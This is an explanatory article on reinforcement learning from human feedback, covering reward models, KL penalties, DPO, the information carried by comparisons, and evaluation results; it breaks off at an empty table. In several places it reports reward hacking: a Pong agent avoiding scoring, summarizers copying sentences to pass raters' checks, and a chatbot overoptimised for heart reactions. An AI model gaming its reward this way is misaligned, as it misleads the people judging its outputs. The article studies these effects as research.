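# Human feedback as a training signal for language models, and whether it keeps them anchored to human data

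## What is human feedback, and what would it mean to stay anchored to human data?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' outputs. People compare two or more outputs and pick the best. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those picks, and training then makes the system more likely to produce outputs with high predicted approval. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots and video games, then applied it to language models in 2019. It became famous in 2022 with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot.

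A language model learns most of what it knows from text. Until recently, people wrote nearly all of that text, but models now write a good deal of it. Many researchers worry that models trained on the output of other models will get worse. One reply is that human feedback keeps models tied to people, however much machine-written text they train on. Whether this is true depends on how the feedback works and what "tied to people" means.

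### From raw text to an assistant

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Developers gather text, split it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In *Lecture 1* of a course on RLHF, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert says that developers usually train on 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, which they filter from a pool ten to twenty times larger.

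Most of this text still comes from people, but how much varies from model to model. *K2-V2* (2025) describes an open model whose developers put natural text first to keep it "grounded in real-world distributions". Their sources still included about 950 billion words of questions and answers that another model had written from existing documents. Text that a model writes for use in training is called synthetic data. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens of web text and synthetic data, and its developers had generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens. The corpus in *It's All Training* (2026) is entirely synthetic, but it started from 50,000 Wikipedia articles, so people still supplied the raw material.

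Pretraining produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base, a strong model from Meta, receives the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The continuation begins with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. This is expected, because the model learned to predict web pages, and web pages run on like that. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through the later stages of training, responds to the same words with two sentences saying that Bush was president and giving the dates of his two terms.

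Those later stages are called post-training. They usually start with imitation. People write example answers to a range of prompts, and the model trains on them by the same next-token prediction as before. This teaches it to answer questions instead of extending them. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes two weaknesses of imitation. The training objective doesn't distinguish important errors, such as making up a fact, from trivial ones, such as choosing the wrong synonym. It also pushes the model to reproduce the poor examples along with the good ones.

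Judging whole answers avoids both problems. In an example from Lambert's lecture, a rater compares two answers to a prompt for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. The rater picks Answer A, which names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter the short, blue wavelengths of sunlight more than the longer ones. Answer B attributes the colour to the way light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff", and ends with "it's basically just physics".

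The record contains only that pick. The rater has not written a better sentence, corrected B, or noted whether the physics or the tone decided the choice. In the usual set-up, a model wrote both answers. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, so developers collect thousands of these comparisons and train the reward model to generalise from them. Lambert adds that much of what is called human feedback today is AI feedback, in which a model makes the choice.

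### From backflips to ChatGPT

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and someone has to specify in advance what earns reward. This is easy for a game with a score but not for a household robot. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern method to two groups who independently proposed in 2011 to infer the goal from people's preferences between behaviours.

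Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made the idea work with large neural networks. Their raters watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which they preferred, typically in three to five seconds. In the best-known demonstration, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in under an hour. They could not have written a formula for a good backflip or steered the robot through one, but the method only required them to recognize one.

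In the same experiments, when the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the goal, and the system exploited the gap. In the video game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to extremely long rallies. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the system learns, because its behaviour moves away from the behaviour they judged at the start.

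Two years later Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They added a penalty for drifting too far from the pretrained model, which helped keep the text coherent. Simple changes of style needed only 5,000 comparisons, while summarization needed 60,000. The summarization models became "smart copiers" that took whole sentences from the source, yet raters preferred their summaries even to ones people had written. The researchers suspected that raters were checking for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy, in which case the model had learned to pass that test.

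Stiennon and colleagues responded by supervising the raters much more closely, with detailed instructions, regular comments on their work and a shared chat room for questions. Raters then agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. They again preferred the trained models' summaries, this time of Reddit posts, to the posters' own. One post was by a nervous 20-year-old with a first date the next day. The poster's summary reads, in part, "First date after 3 years in a relationship", which muddles the story. The model's summary includes the first-ever date, the bicycle ride to the beach and the nerves. Training a model to produce text that people judge to be good is evidently a different goal from training it to match text that people write.

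The recipe that became standard comes from InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built from GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Forty contractors did most of the human work, writing example answers for about 13,000 prompts and ranking the model's outputs for about 33,000. The final stage, reinforcement learning, used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels, because the reward model now scored the outputs in place of the contractors. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and they did not equate those preferences with "human values" at large. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it said it had used the same methods, with slight differences in how it collected the data.

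### The worry and the reply

Model collapse is the loss of quality or variety in models that train, generation after generation, on the output of earlier models. Yarin Gal, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, explains the mechanism in *The Collapse of GPT*, published in Communications of the ACM. Any batch of generated text is a finite sample, so it will leave out some rare parts of language. The next model is not trained on them and cannot pass them on. Over many generations, the unusual parts of language disappear and the common parts make up a growing share of the text. Researchers still disagree about how serious the danger is. *Position* (2025) contrasts the view that any lasting share of synthetic data does critical damage with the view that a steady minimum of real data is enough to prevent runaway error.

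The hope that human judgement solves the problem is about as old as ChatGPT. The pseudonymous writer Gwern gave an early version in *Model Collapse Won't Happen*, an essay on image generators whose central premise was that "it is easier to recognize good samples than to create them". People who share the good pictures and mock the bad ones are sorting training data for the next model, even if they don't mean to. Gal similarly argues that people do not post everything a chatbot gives them, and tend to leave out text that is false or senseless. In RLHF, people do this sorting on purpose. A 2025 version of Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the method as "deeply rooted in the idea of keeping a human influence" on models.

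In its strongest form, the argument is that people will still judge models' outputs even if AI text fills the web and every future model pretrains on it. They do this informally when they decide what to publish, and formally when companies pay them to compare answers. Because judging is easier than writing, they can pull a model towards text better than they could have written themselves. Each new generation of models goes through this again, so a human signal keeps entering, whatever the proportion of machine text in the corpus.

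*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that generative models trained on their own curated output optimize human preferences. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) says in its review of the field that this kind of filtering can prevent collapse. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) also finds that selection can prevent collapse, and analyses the conditions under which it works.

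In *Escaping Collapse*, Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025) study a training loop in which a model produces several answers to each prompt and a check keeps the good ones. Prompts that still lack a good answer go to an outside source, which may be a person. The next model trains on both sets of answers, and the loop repeats. They prove that the loop converges on a model that answers almost every prompt correctly, even if the outside source gets only a small fixed fraction of its answers right.

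The proof assumes a check that separates good answers from bad ones without error, which is realistic for arithmetic but much less so for advice or history. It also requires the new signal to come from outside the model that wrote the data, but that signal does not have to be human. Amin and colleagues count ratings by a separate model as one way to supply it. So the theorem supports outside correction in general, and human feedback only as one form of it.

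### Three meanings of "anchored"

People who say that feedback keeps a model anchored to human data may have any of three things in mind.

- (a) The model's output stays close to human writing. Its vocabulary, its sentence patterns and the spread of things it might say resemble what people would have written.
- (b) Human judgement decides which outputs training reinforces. If people's preferences changed, the model's behaviour would change with them.
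- (c) New human knowledge keeps entering the model. It picks up discoveries, events and experiences that were missing from its earlier training text.

A model can respond to human judgement without staying close to human writing or taking in anything new, though these are easy to confuse because they all involve people. The overuse of words like "delve" and "intricate" in AI text is a good example. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, took nearly 10,000 abstracts of biomedical papers from 2020, cut each in half, and had two versions of a small Llama model write the second half. One was the base model, and the other had been through post-training, including training on preferences. The post-trained version used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of those more often than the scientists had in the original second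 halves. The adjective "nuanced" went from 0.6 uses per million words to 51.

To find out whether raters might be responsible, Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people in countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, since AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. Each participant read pairs of abstracts matched as closely as possible in content and length, but one version contained many more of the suspect words. After they excluded careless participants, 52.4 per cent of the remaining 4,039 ratings favoured the version with more of those words. Juzek and Ward hypothesise that training on many such choices turns this slight preference into a model's habitual use of the words.

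The link to feedback is an inference, because post-training changed the Llama model in other ways too. The preference was also reversed in pairs where the richer version contained "nuanced". Still, if the hypothesis is right, human judgement steered the model, as sense (b) requires. It would also have moved the model away from the way scientists write, which is a failure in sense (a). The model learned no biomedicine from the exercise, because a model had written both versions of each abstract from the same list of keywords, and choosing one added no facts to either.

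Each sense therefore needs its own test. The test for closeness to human writing is to measure how much model text differs from human text. Responsiveness to human judgement depends on who the judges are and how much of their judgement the reward model preserves. The intake of knowledge depends on what a comparison can convey, because a rater may know something that the model does not but can report only a preference for A or B.

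## How does a human judgement change a language model?

In RLHF, a rater's choice changes the language model only through the reward model. Developers sample answers from the language model, collect raters' comparisons of them, fit the reward model to those comparisons, and train the language model against it. They usually repeat this cycle several times, each time collecting comparisons of the newly trained model's answers.

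### From choices to scores

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on the chat model of that name, describes a typical way to collect comparisons. Each rater wrote a prompt and received two answers from two variants of the model, run at different temperatures (temperature controls how random the output is). The rater chose the better answer and said whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. The choice is always relative, so both answers may be wrong, but a model can still learn from the comparison, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains.

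Turning choices into scores requires an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score, r, and that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

A gap of 0 gives a 50 per cent chance, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of these figures, so only the gaps between scores matter. The formula also assumes that all raters share a single scale. If half the raters want short answers and the other half want long ones, the best fit gives short and long answers the same score, as it would if nobody cared about length.

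The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a different final layer, so that it produces one number for a whole answer instead of probabilities for the next token. It starts with what the language model learned in pretraining. Developers then adjust its parameters to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula, by minimising −log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer) averaged over all the comparisons. This loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one. If it scores the chosen answer one point below, the loss is 1.31 and the correction to the parameters is larger.

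A reward model reproduces its raters' judgements only roughly. Llama 2's reward model for helpfulness matched the raters' choices in 63 per cent of the comparisons in Meta's own helpfulness test set. The figure rose to 81 per cent when raters had called one answer significantly better, and fell to 55 per cent when they saw almost no difference. Part of the shortfall comes from the raters, who also agree with one another less often when two answers are close in quality.

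### From scores to a new model

In the next stage, the reward model scores the language model's answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of those that score better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. With nothing else in the objective, the model would drift towards whatever answers the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, the reference model, and charge the new model for moving away from it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as maximising

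average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

The second term is the KL penalty. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For each answer sampled from the new model, we divide the new model's probability of that answer by the reference model's and take the logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms, and it is zero if the two models are identical. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that many implementations apply the penalty to every token but the reward model's score only at the end of the answer.

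This problem has an exact solution. For every possible answer to a prompt,

new probability = reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. The objective can be rearranged into β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between the new model and this solution. Nothing in training affects the first part, and the second part costs nothing only when the new model matches the solution exactly.

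Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference model gives A 70 per cent of the time, B 25 per cent and C 5 per cent, but raters like C best, so the answers have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 respectively. With β = 1, the formula multiplies the three probabilities by exp(0), exp(1) and exp(2), which are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. That gives 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37. Dividing each by their total, 1.75, gives new probabilities of 40, 39 and 21 per cent. With β = 0.5, the multipliers are 1, 7.39 and 54.6.

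| | Reward | Reference model | New model, β = 1 | New model, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Answer B | 1 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Answer C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Average reward | | 0.35 | 0.81 | 1.38 |
| KL divergence from reference | | 0 | 0.25 | 1.11 |

With the stricter penalty, A remains the most common answer even though raters like it least, because the reference model strongly favoured it. Halving the penalty makes C the most common. If there were also an answer D that raters would love, with a reward of 10, but the reference model gave it probability zero, its probability would remain zero for any value of β. The reward only multiplies the reference model's probability, and zero times exp(10) is zero.

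Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which aims for the same solution without a separate reward model. They rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities. The reward of an answer is then β × log(new probability / reference probability), plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards, so the shared term cancels out. The Bradley-Terry formula can then predict the raters' choices from the two models' probabilities, and developers can train the language model directly until those predictions fit the comparisons. In the example, with β = 1, the probability of C rises from 0.05 to 0.21 and that of A falls from 0.70 to 0.40. The logarithms of those two ratios differ by 2, which is the gap between their rewards. DPO still uses a reference model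 and a β, but it usually trains on a fixed set of comparisons, without the model writing new answers.

### Where the pull towards human text comes from

If every answer had the same reward, the multipliers would all be equal and the new model would be identical to the reference model. The same happens if β is very large. In the mathematics of RLHF, then, the reference model and the KL penalty keep the model close to human text, while the feedback supplies the reward that moves it away. This is a problem for the claim that feedback keeps a model close to human writing, which was sense (a) of "anchored".

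The penalty also ties the model to human writing only to the extent that the reference model was trained on it. If the reference model learned from a corpus full of machine-written text, the penalty preserves habits from that text too. Developers can create a more direct tie by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

In practice the penalty is often weak. Meta set its weight, β, at 0.01 for the smaller Llama 2 models and 0.005 for the larger ones. At 0.01, the ideal solution would multiply an answer's odds by exp(100), a number with 44 digits, for a one-point lead in reward. Meta ran only 200 to 400 rounds of updates and used a separate set of prompts to decide when to stop, so training must have ended long before the model reached that solution. Stopping early probably did much to keep the model near its starting point.

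Some recent training methods drop the penalty. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a science and mathematics model, removes it because the reference model would not fit in the memory of the developers' two processors. *Empowering RepoQA-Agent based on Reinforcement Learning Driven by Monte-carlo Tree Search* (2025) removes it to let the model explore more freely. Both train on questions with known answers, where a correct answer is a safer target than a reward model's estimate of what people like. But *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) also omits the penalty by default, though its tasks have no checkable answers and it uses models as judges. Adding a penalty at four strengths did not stop the trained model from exploiting its judge's mistakes.

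Others still find the penalty necessary. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) calls it crucial because models trained without it become less coherent. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), a common algorithm got worse during training when the researchers removed the penalty. Their models started from scratch, however, and the penalty tied each one to a recent snapshot of itself. It kept training stable without connecting the models to human text. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still describes the penalty as typical of RLHF, but developers can turn it down or off.

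Researchers can also move the reference model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that resetting the reference to the current model at intervals worked better than keeping the original reference, even when the penalty for moving away from the original was gradually weakened. In the three-answer example, one round at β = 1 gives probabilities of 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. If these become the new reference and training repeats with the same rewards and the same β, the probabilities become 0.13, 0.35 and 0.52. A single round at β = 0.5 from the original reference would give exactly the same result, because the reset removes the penalty for the distance already covered. Repeated selection of a model's outputs compounds in the same way, as *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*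 proves for an idealised case.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta kept a KL penalty, but used a running average of the initial model and later versions as the reference. As this reference moves, the penalty increasingly ties the model to its own recent versions.

### What the model can already say

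The ideal solution only reweights answers that the reference model could already give. A real language model gives almost every token some probability, so few answers have a probability of exactly zero. But as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, the probability of a whole answer can be extremely small. If an answer has 50 tokens and each has a 1 in 100 chance, the answer has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance.

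In theory, a lead of about 2.3 points in reward would be enough to make even such an improbable answer common at Llama 2's β of 0.01. But the formula covers every possible answer, while the model learns only from answers it produces during training, and it will never produce this one. Even Answer C in the example, which has a probability of 5 per cent, has an 81 per cent chance of not appearing among four samples, and its high reward has no effect until it appears.

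Over thousands of updates, a model can reach answers that the reference model would practically never have given. After each update, the changed model writes the next answers. Suppose answers B and C begin with the same unusual first step. When B earns a good reward, that step becomes more likely, and so does C. The model also uses the same parameters for all prompts, so a habit rewarded on one prompt can show up in answers to others. The model reaches these new answers by recombining and extending what it already does, and the reward only indicates which attempts went better.

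A model trained on its own samples can also lose abilities. Up to the third RLHF version of Llama 2, Meta generated several answers to each prompt with the previous version and trained only on the highest-scoring one. The third version improved overall but became worse at writing rhyming lines. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training set, and reported that this largely solved the problem. It also found that, when drawing 10 to 100 samples from the trained model, the best results came at a temperature between 1.2 and 1.3, which is higher than usual.

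The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes exploration as far from solved. When a base model almost never succeeds at a task, developers usually train it further on text that contains examples of the behaviour they want, rather than relying on reinforcement learning to discover it. This stage is called mid-training and comes before reinforcement learning.

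### How much information is in a comparison?

A comparison carries at most one bit if it records only which response was preferred, so the 1.42 million comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2 carry at most 177 kilobytes, about the size of a small photograph. Meta also recorded the strength of each preference in four grades, and counting those would at most triple the total.

These are upper limits, and disagreement among raters lowers the real figure. A rater who picks the better answer 73 per cent of the time conveys only about 0.16 bits per judgement. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues had three people judge each pair. When they tested reward models against a single person's choices, they could hardly tell a trained model from an untrained one. The improvement from training showed only on pairs where all three agreed.

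Pretraining provides far more information than human comparisons do. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) uses the rule of thumb that training text holds roughly one bit of information per token. At that rate, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens holds 10 trillion bits, or 1.25 terabytes, which is ten million times as much as a million comparisons. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 had room to store about three bits per token of its training data. Neither figure measures useful knowledge, since much of the information in a text is its exact wording. Even if only a thousandth of the corpus's information were useful, that would still be ten thousand times as much as the comparisons hold.

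The prompts are a small exception. Llama 2's raters wrote them, and they averaged 31 tokens, so the collection contains about 44 million tokens of new human writing. By the same rule of thumb, that is about 5.6 megabytes, or roughly thirty times as much as the choices. However, the standard objective does not train the model to reproduce this text, and the prompts mainly determine which subjects the model practises on.

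Thinking Machines also worked out how much a model can learn from each episode of reinforcement learning, meaning one prompt, one answer and one score. In the usual algorithms, an update is the change in parameters that would make the sampled answer more likely, multiplied by a single number, the advantage, which measures how much better the answer scored than expected. The model and its answer determine that change in parameters, so an episode can convey no more about the reward than the advantage does, even if the answer runs to thousands of tokens. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, this is at most one bit. If every answer fails, the advantage is always zero and the model learns nothing.

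Thinking Machines tested a consequence of this limit. It trained the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 answers to each. That makes 320,000 episodes and at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes, of information. Learning so little should require very few adjustable parameters. The company froze the original parameters and trained only about three million new ones, and the model learned as well as when all eight billion could change. The reward was for correct answers rather than human approval, and the limit applies to this family of algorithms, not to reinforcement learning in general.

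RLHF has a further limit because its scores come from a reward model, not people. Ziegler and colleagues planned for two million episodes in a training run, while their summarization models used 60,000 human comparisons, so the reward model scored about 33 answers for each comparison. Kaufmann and colleagues describe this as a form of semi-supervised learning, in which the reward model is trained on labelled examples and the language model is then trained on unlabelled ones. Longer training can make fuller use of the reward model, but it adds no human information because all the scores derive from the same human comparisons.

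The reward model generalises from these choices using what it learned in pretraining. The rater who preferred the explanation of Rayleigh scattering may also have taught it to favour precise answers about tides or magnets. It can make that connection because it has already learned a good deal of physics from text.

Even so few bits can matter. The simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which carry at most 113 bytes of information. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, which its author labels as speculative, argues that the bits in a reward count for more because they concern what developers want to improve, whereas most of the bits in pretraining concern words that make little difference to whether an answer succeeds. On this account, reinforcement learning can quickly improve a skill when the base model is already close to it, but could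 never teach a language from scratch.

A few kilobytes of choices can be enough to steer a model, so they can anchor it in one of the three senses, by making it responsive to human judgement. But they are far too little to keep it supplied with new human knowledge, which is another of those senses.

### Why comparisons go stale

A reward model is reliable only for answers like the ones that raters have compared. Suppose raters see answers of one to three paragraphs and usually prefer the longer one. Their comparisons fit the rules "longer is better" and "three paragraphs is best" equally well. Training then pushes the language model towards longer answers, and soon it writes ten paragraphs. The two rules disagree about answers this long, and the old comparisons can't show which is right. Until people judge some ten-paragraph answers, training relies on judgements of shorter answers that the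 model no longer gives.

Christiano and colleagues met this problem in Pong. When Ziegler and colleagues collected comparisons while training a language model, they retrained the reward model 19 times at intervals, using the language model's current answers. This was important for summarization but made little difference to simple changes of style.

Meta trained Llama 2 by the same process on a larger scale. It collected comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive RLHF versions of the model. Each version produced different kinds of answers from the last, and *Llama 2* warns that a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade if it is not trained on the new kinds. Meta therefore gathered comparisons of answers from the latest versions before each new round of training. It also sampled from the previous version, which showed whether the model had improved.

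Nie and colleagues measured how fast a reward model's accuracy can decline. They collected four batches of comparisons between September and December 2024 and tested each reward model on all of them. For ready-made conversations, the September model matched raters' choices 73 per cent of the time on the September batch but only 56 to 58 per cent of the time on the three later ones. For live chats, where raters talked to the chatbot themselves, its accuracy fell from 61 per cent to between 50 and 51 per cent, no better than chance. Adding the October batch to the training data raised accuracy on October's ready-made conversations from 57 to 72 per cent.

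The instructions to raters stayed largely the same throughout, so they are unlikely to explain the drop. The conversations and the product's features were also changing, so the model's own drift is probably only part of the cause. In a separate test, Nie and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two copies of the same model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. User engagement was 10.6 per cent higher with the first copy.

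Old comparisons remain somewhat useful. The December reward model still agreed with raters on 74 per cent of September's ready-made conversations, so it had learned the new batches without forgetting the old. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta put Llama 3 through six rounds of training and collected new comparisons in each. It trained the reward model on all its comparisons, old and new, but used only the latest batches for DPO, which trains the language model directly on the compared answers. As the model improved, Meta also asked raters to write harder prompts in the areas where the model was still weak.

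Developers need fresh comparisons, so they typically buy them in regular batches. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, with the early batches used mostly for calibration. A team needs its training and testing systems ready before the first delivery, because comparisons it cannot use promptly often go to waste.

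## Does human feedback make outputs better?

People usually prefer a model's answers after it has been trained on human feedback. It is harder to tell whether the answers are more accurate, because the people who grade them tend to resemble the people whose choices trained the model. Results are mixed on tests that don't rely on human approval. Models trained on feedback invent fewer facts and repeat fewer common misconceptions, but their confidence can become a worse indicator of accuracy, and some early ones scored lower on standard benchmarks than they had before the training.

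### What raters prefer

The first strong results were for summaries of Reddit posts. Stiennon and colleagues asked raters to compare models' summaries with those the posters had written. Raters preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback 61 per cent of the time. They preferred those from a model ten times its size, which had only learned to imitate posters' summaries, 43 per cent of the time. Raters also scored summaries out of seven, and gave full marks to 45 per cent of those from a 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model, compared with 20 per cent from an imitation model of the same size and 23 per cent from the posters.

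Part of this advantage came from length, since the feedback models wrote longer summaries, which can cover more of a post. Correcting for length lowered the larger model's win rate by about five points, to roughly 65 per cent, and length explained about a third of its lead over the imitation model. The feedback model also summarized news articles almost as well as a model trained on news summaries, though it had no training on news and its summaries were about half as long. Human-written summaries can be easy to beat, however. For the news articles, raters preferred the first three sentences of the article to the human-written reference summary.

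Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on a much wider range of tasks. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers in 85 per cent of comparisons, and in 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt began with examples of how to follow instructions.

Part of that margin comes from GPT-3 being a base model, which continues text. In one hand-picked example, the prompt is an instruction in French to write a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produces three more writing assignments, while InstructGPT writes the story.

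In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe early work at Anthropic with models of up to 52 billion parameters. They hired professional writers to play the assistant in conversations, then asked crowdworkers to compare the writers' replies with a model's. The crowdworkers preferred the model's replies about 57 per cent of the time, though Bai and colleagues caution that this may not reflect performance on real tasks.

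They also tested whether fresh comparisons help. They trained one model on about 44,000 comparisons, mostly of answers by early models. They trained another on the same number, but two-thirds of these involved better answers, either selected by an early reward model or written by models already trained on feedback. All other settings were identical, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model.

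### Why a high win rate doesn't prove accuracy

Suppose raters score each answer by adding points for accuracy to points for polish. If training adds one point of polish to every answer and leaves accuracy unchanged, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the new model will beat the old one 73 per cent of the time. A second group of raters with the same tastes would get the same result. The win rate shows that the model now produces more of what raters like, but not whether accuracy or polish improved.

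Ouyang and colleagues hired a separate group of raters who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did. The model had therefore learned more than the quirks of forty contractors. But the new raters came from the same vendors and may have missed the same errors. Ouyang and colleagues also put helpfulness first when collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final grading. This made the test stricter, but raters can only penalise the errors they notice, and they may miss a wrong answer that is persuasive.

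Human grading exposes a reward model's mistakes better than the model's own scores do. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarization models, each optimised more strongly than the last against an early reward model. Raters liked the summaries more at first, then less, while the reward model's predicted approval kept rising. Eventually, the summaries it scored higher tended to be the ones raters liked less. The raters could expose this overoptimisation only because they did not share the reward model's mistakes.

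### Expert raters and live users

More recent work has improved the quality of the judging. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons that NVIDIA collected from more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. At least three people judged each pair of responses and wrote a sentence or two explaining their choice. Judges of science and mathematics needed a relevant degree, judges of code needed experience as software engineers, and no judge could use a language model to help them decide. The researchers discarded pairs on which the judges disagreed widely.

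They then trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained, using reward models built from these comparisons. Training with the best reward model raised its score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, from 62.4 to 87.0. It also improved on two other chat benchmarks. AI models grade all three benchmarks, so the higher scores don't show that people would prefer the outputs.

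Another reason for caution is that the reward model behind the best result, trained on the English comparisons, was influenced much more by length than a second one trained on comparisons in other languages. When both answers were short, each reward model scored the right one above the wrong one about 85 per cent of the time. When the wrong answer was long, the figure fell to 60 per cent for the English reward model and 78 per cent for the multilingual one. However, training against the multilingual reward model raised the Arena Hard score only to 69.8.

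The two reward models were also trained on different subjects and languages, so this comparison can't show why one produced a larger gain. But some of the 25-point rise may come from length and formatting that both the English reward model and the AI judges score highly.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta used ordinary users' reactions as a training signal. They trained a reward model to predict when a user of the Meta AI chatbot would respond to a message with a heart emoji, which happens about once in a thousand messages. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with the same helpfulness and safety rewards, learned from expert raters, varying only the weight given to the predicted hearts. They randomly assigned users to the versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

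| Weight on predicted hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent increase raised the rate of hearts from 0.1 to 0.128 per cent of messages. The smaller increase is less certain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from just under 1 per cent to nearly 19 per cent. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone.

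Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one in the training data. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye at every turn, even to a user typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues also report that their heart-predicting model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones.

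Because only the weight changed, the experiment is good evidence that training on feedback changes how people respond to a product. But two kinds of human feedback conflicted, as the helpfulness score fell while users gave more hearts. That score comes from a reward model that predicts expert raters' choices, so whether the chatbot got better depends on whether users' or expert raters' approval counts.

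Users know best what they wanted from their own questions, but as Cai and Li (2025) point out in *Users as Annotators*, nobody checks how carefully they choose between answers. Cai and Li propose showing users one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, then estimating each user's attentiveness from how often they pick the stronger model's answer. In their experiments, they assume that all careful users favour the stronger model at the same known rate. On this assumption, someone who reads both answers carefully and prefers the weaker model's half the time looks the same as someone clicking at random.

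### Truthfulness and toxicity

Other measures depend less on raters' overall approval. Ouyang and colleagues published scores for the 175-billion-parameter model at each stage of training, which helps separate the effect of imitation from that of human preferences. The last column shows scores for the finished InstructGPT, which also trained on ordinary pretraining text during reinforcement learning. Higher scores are better in every row.

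| | GPT-3 | Imitation only | RLHF | RLHF plus pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
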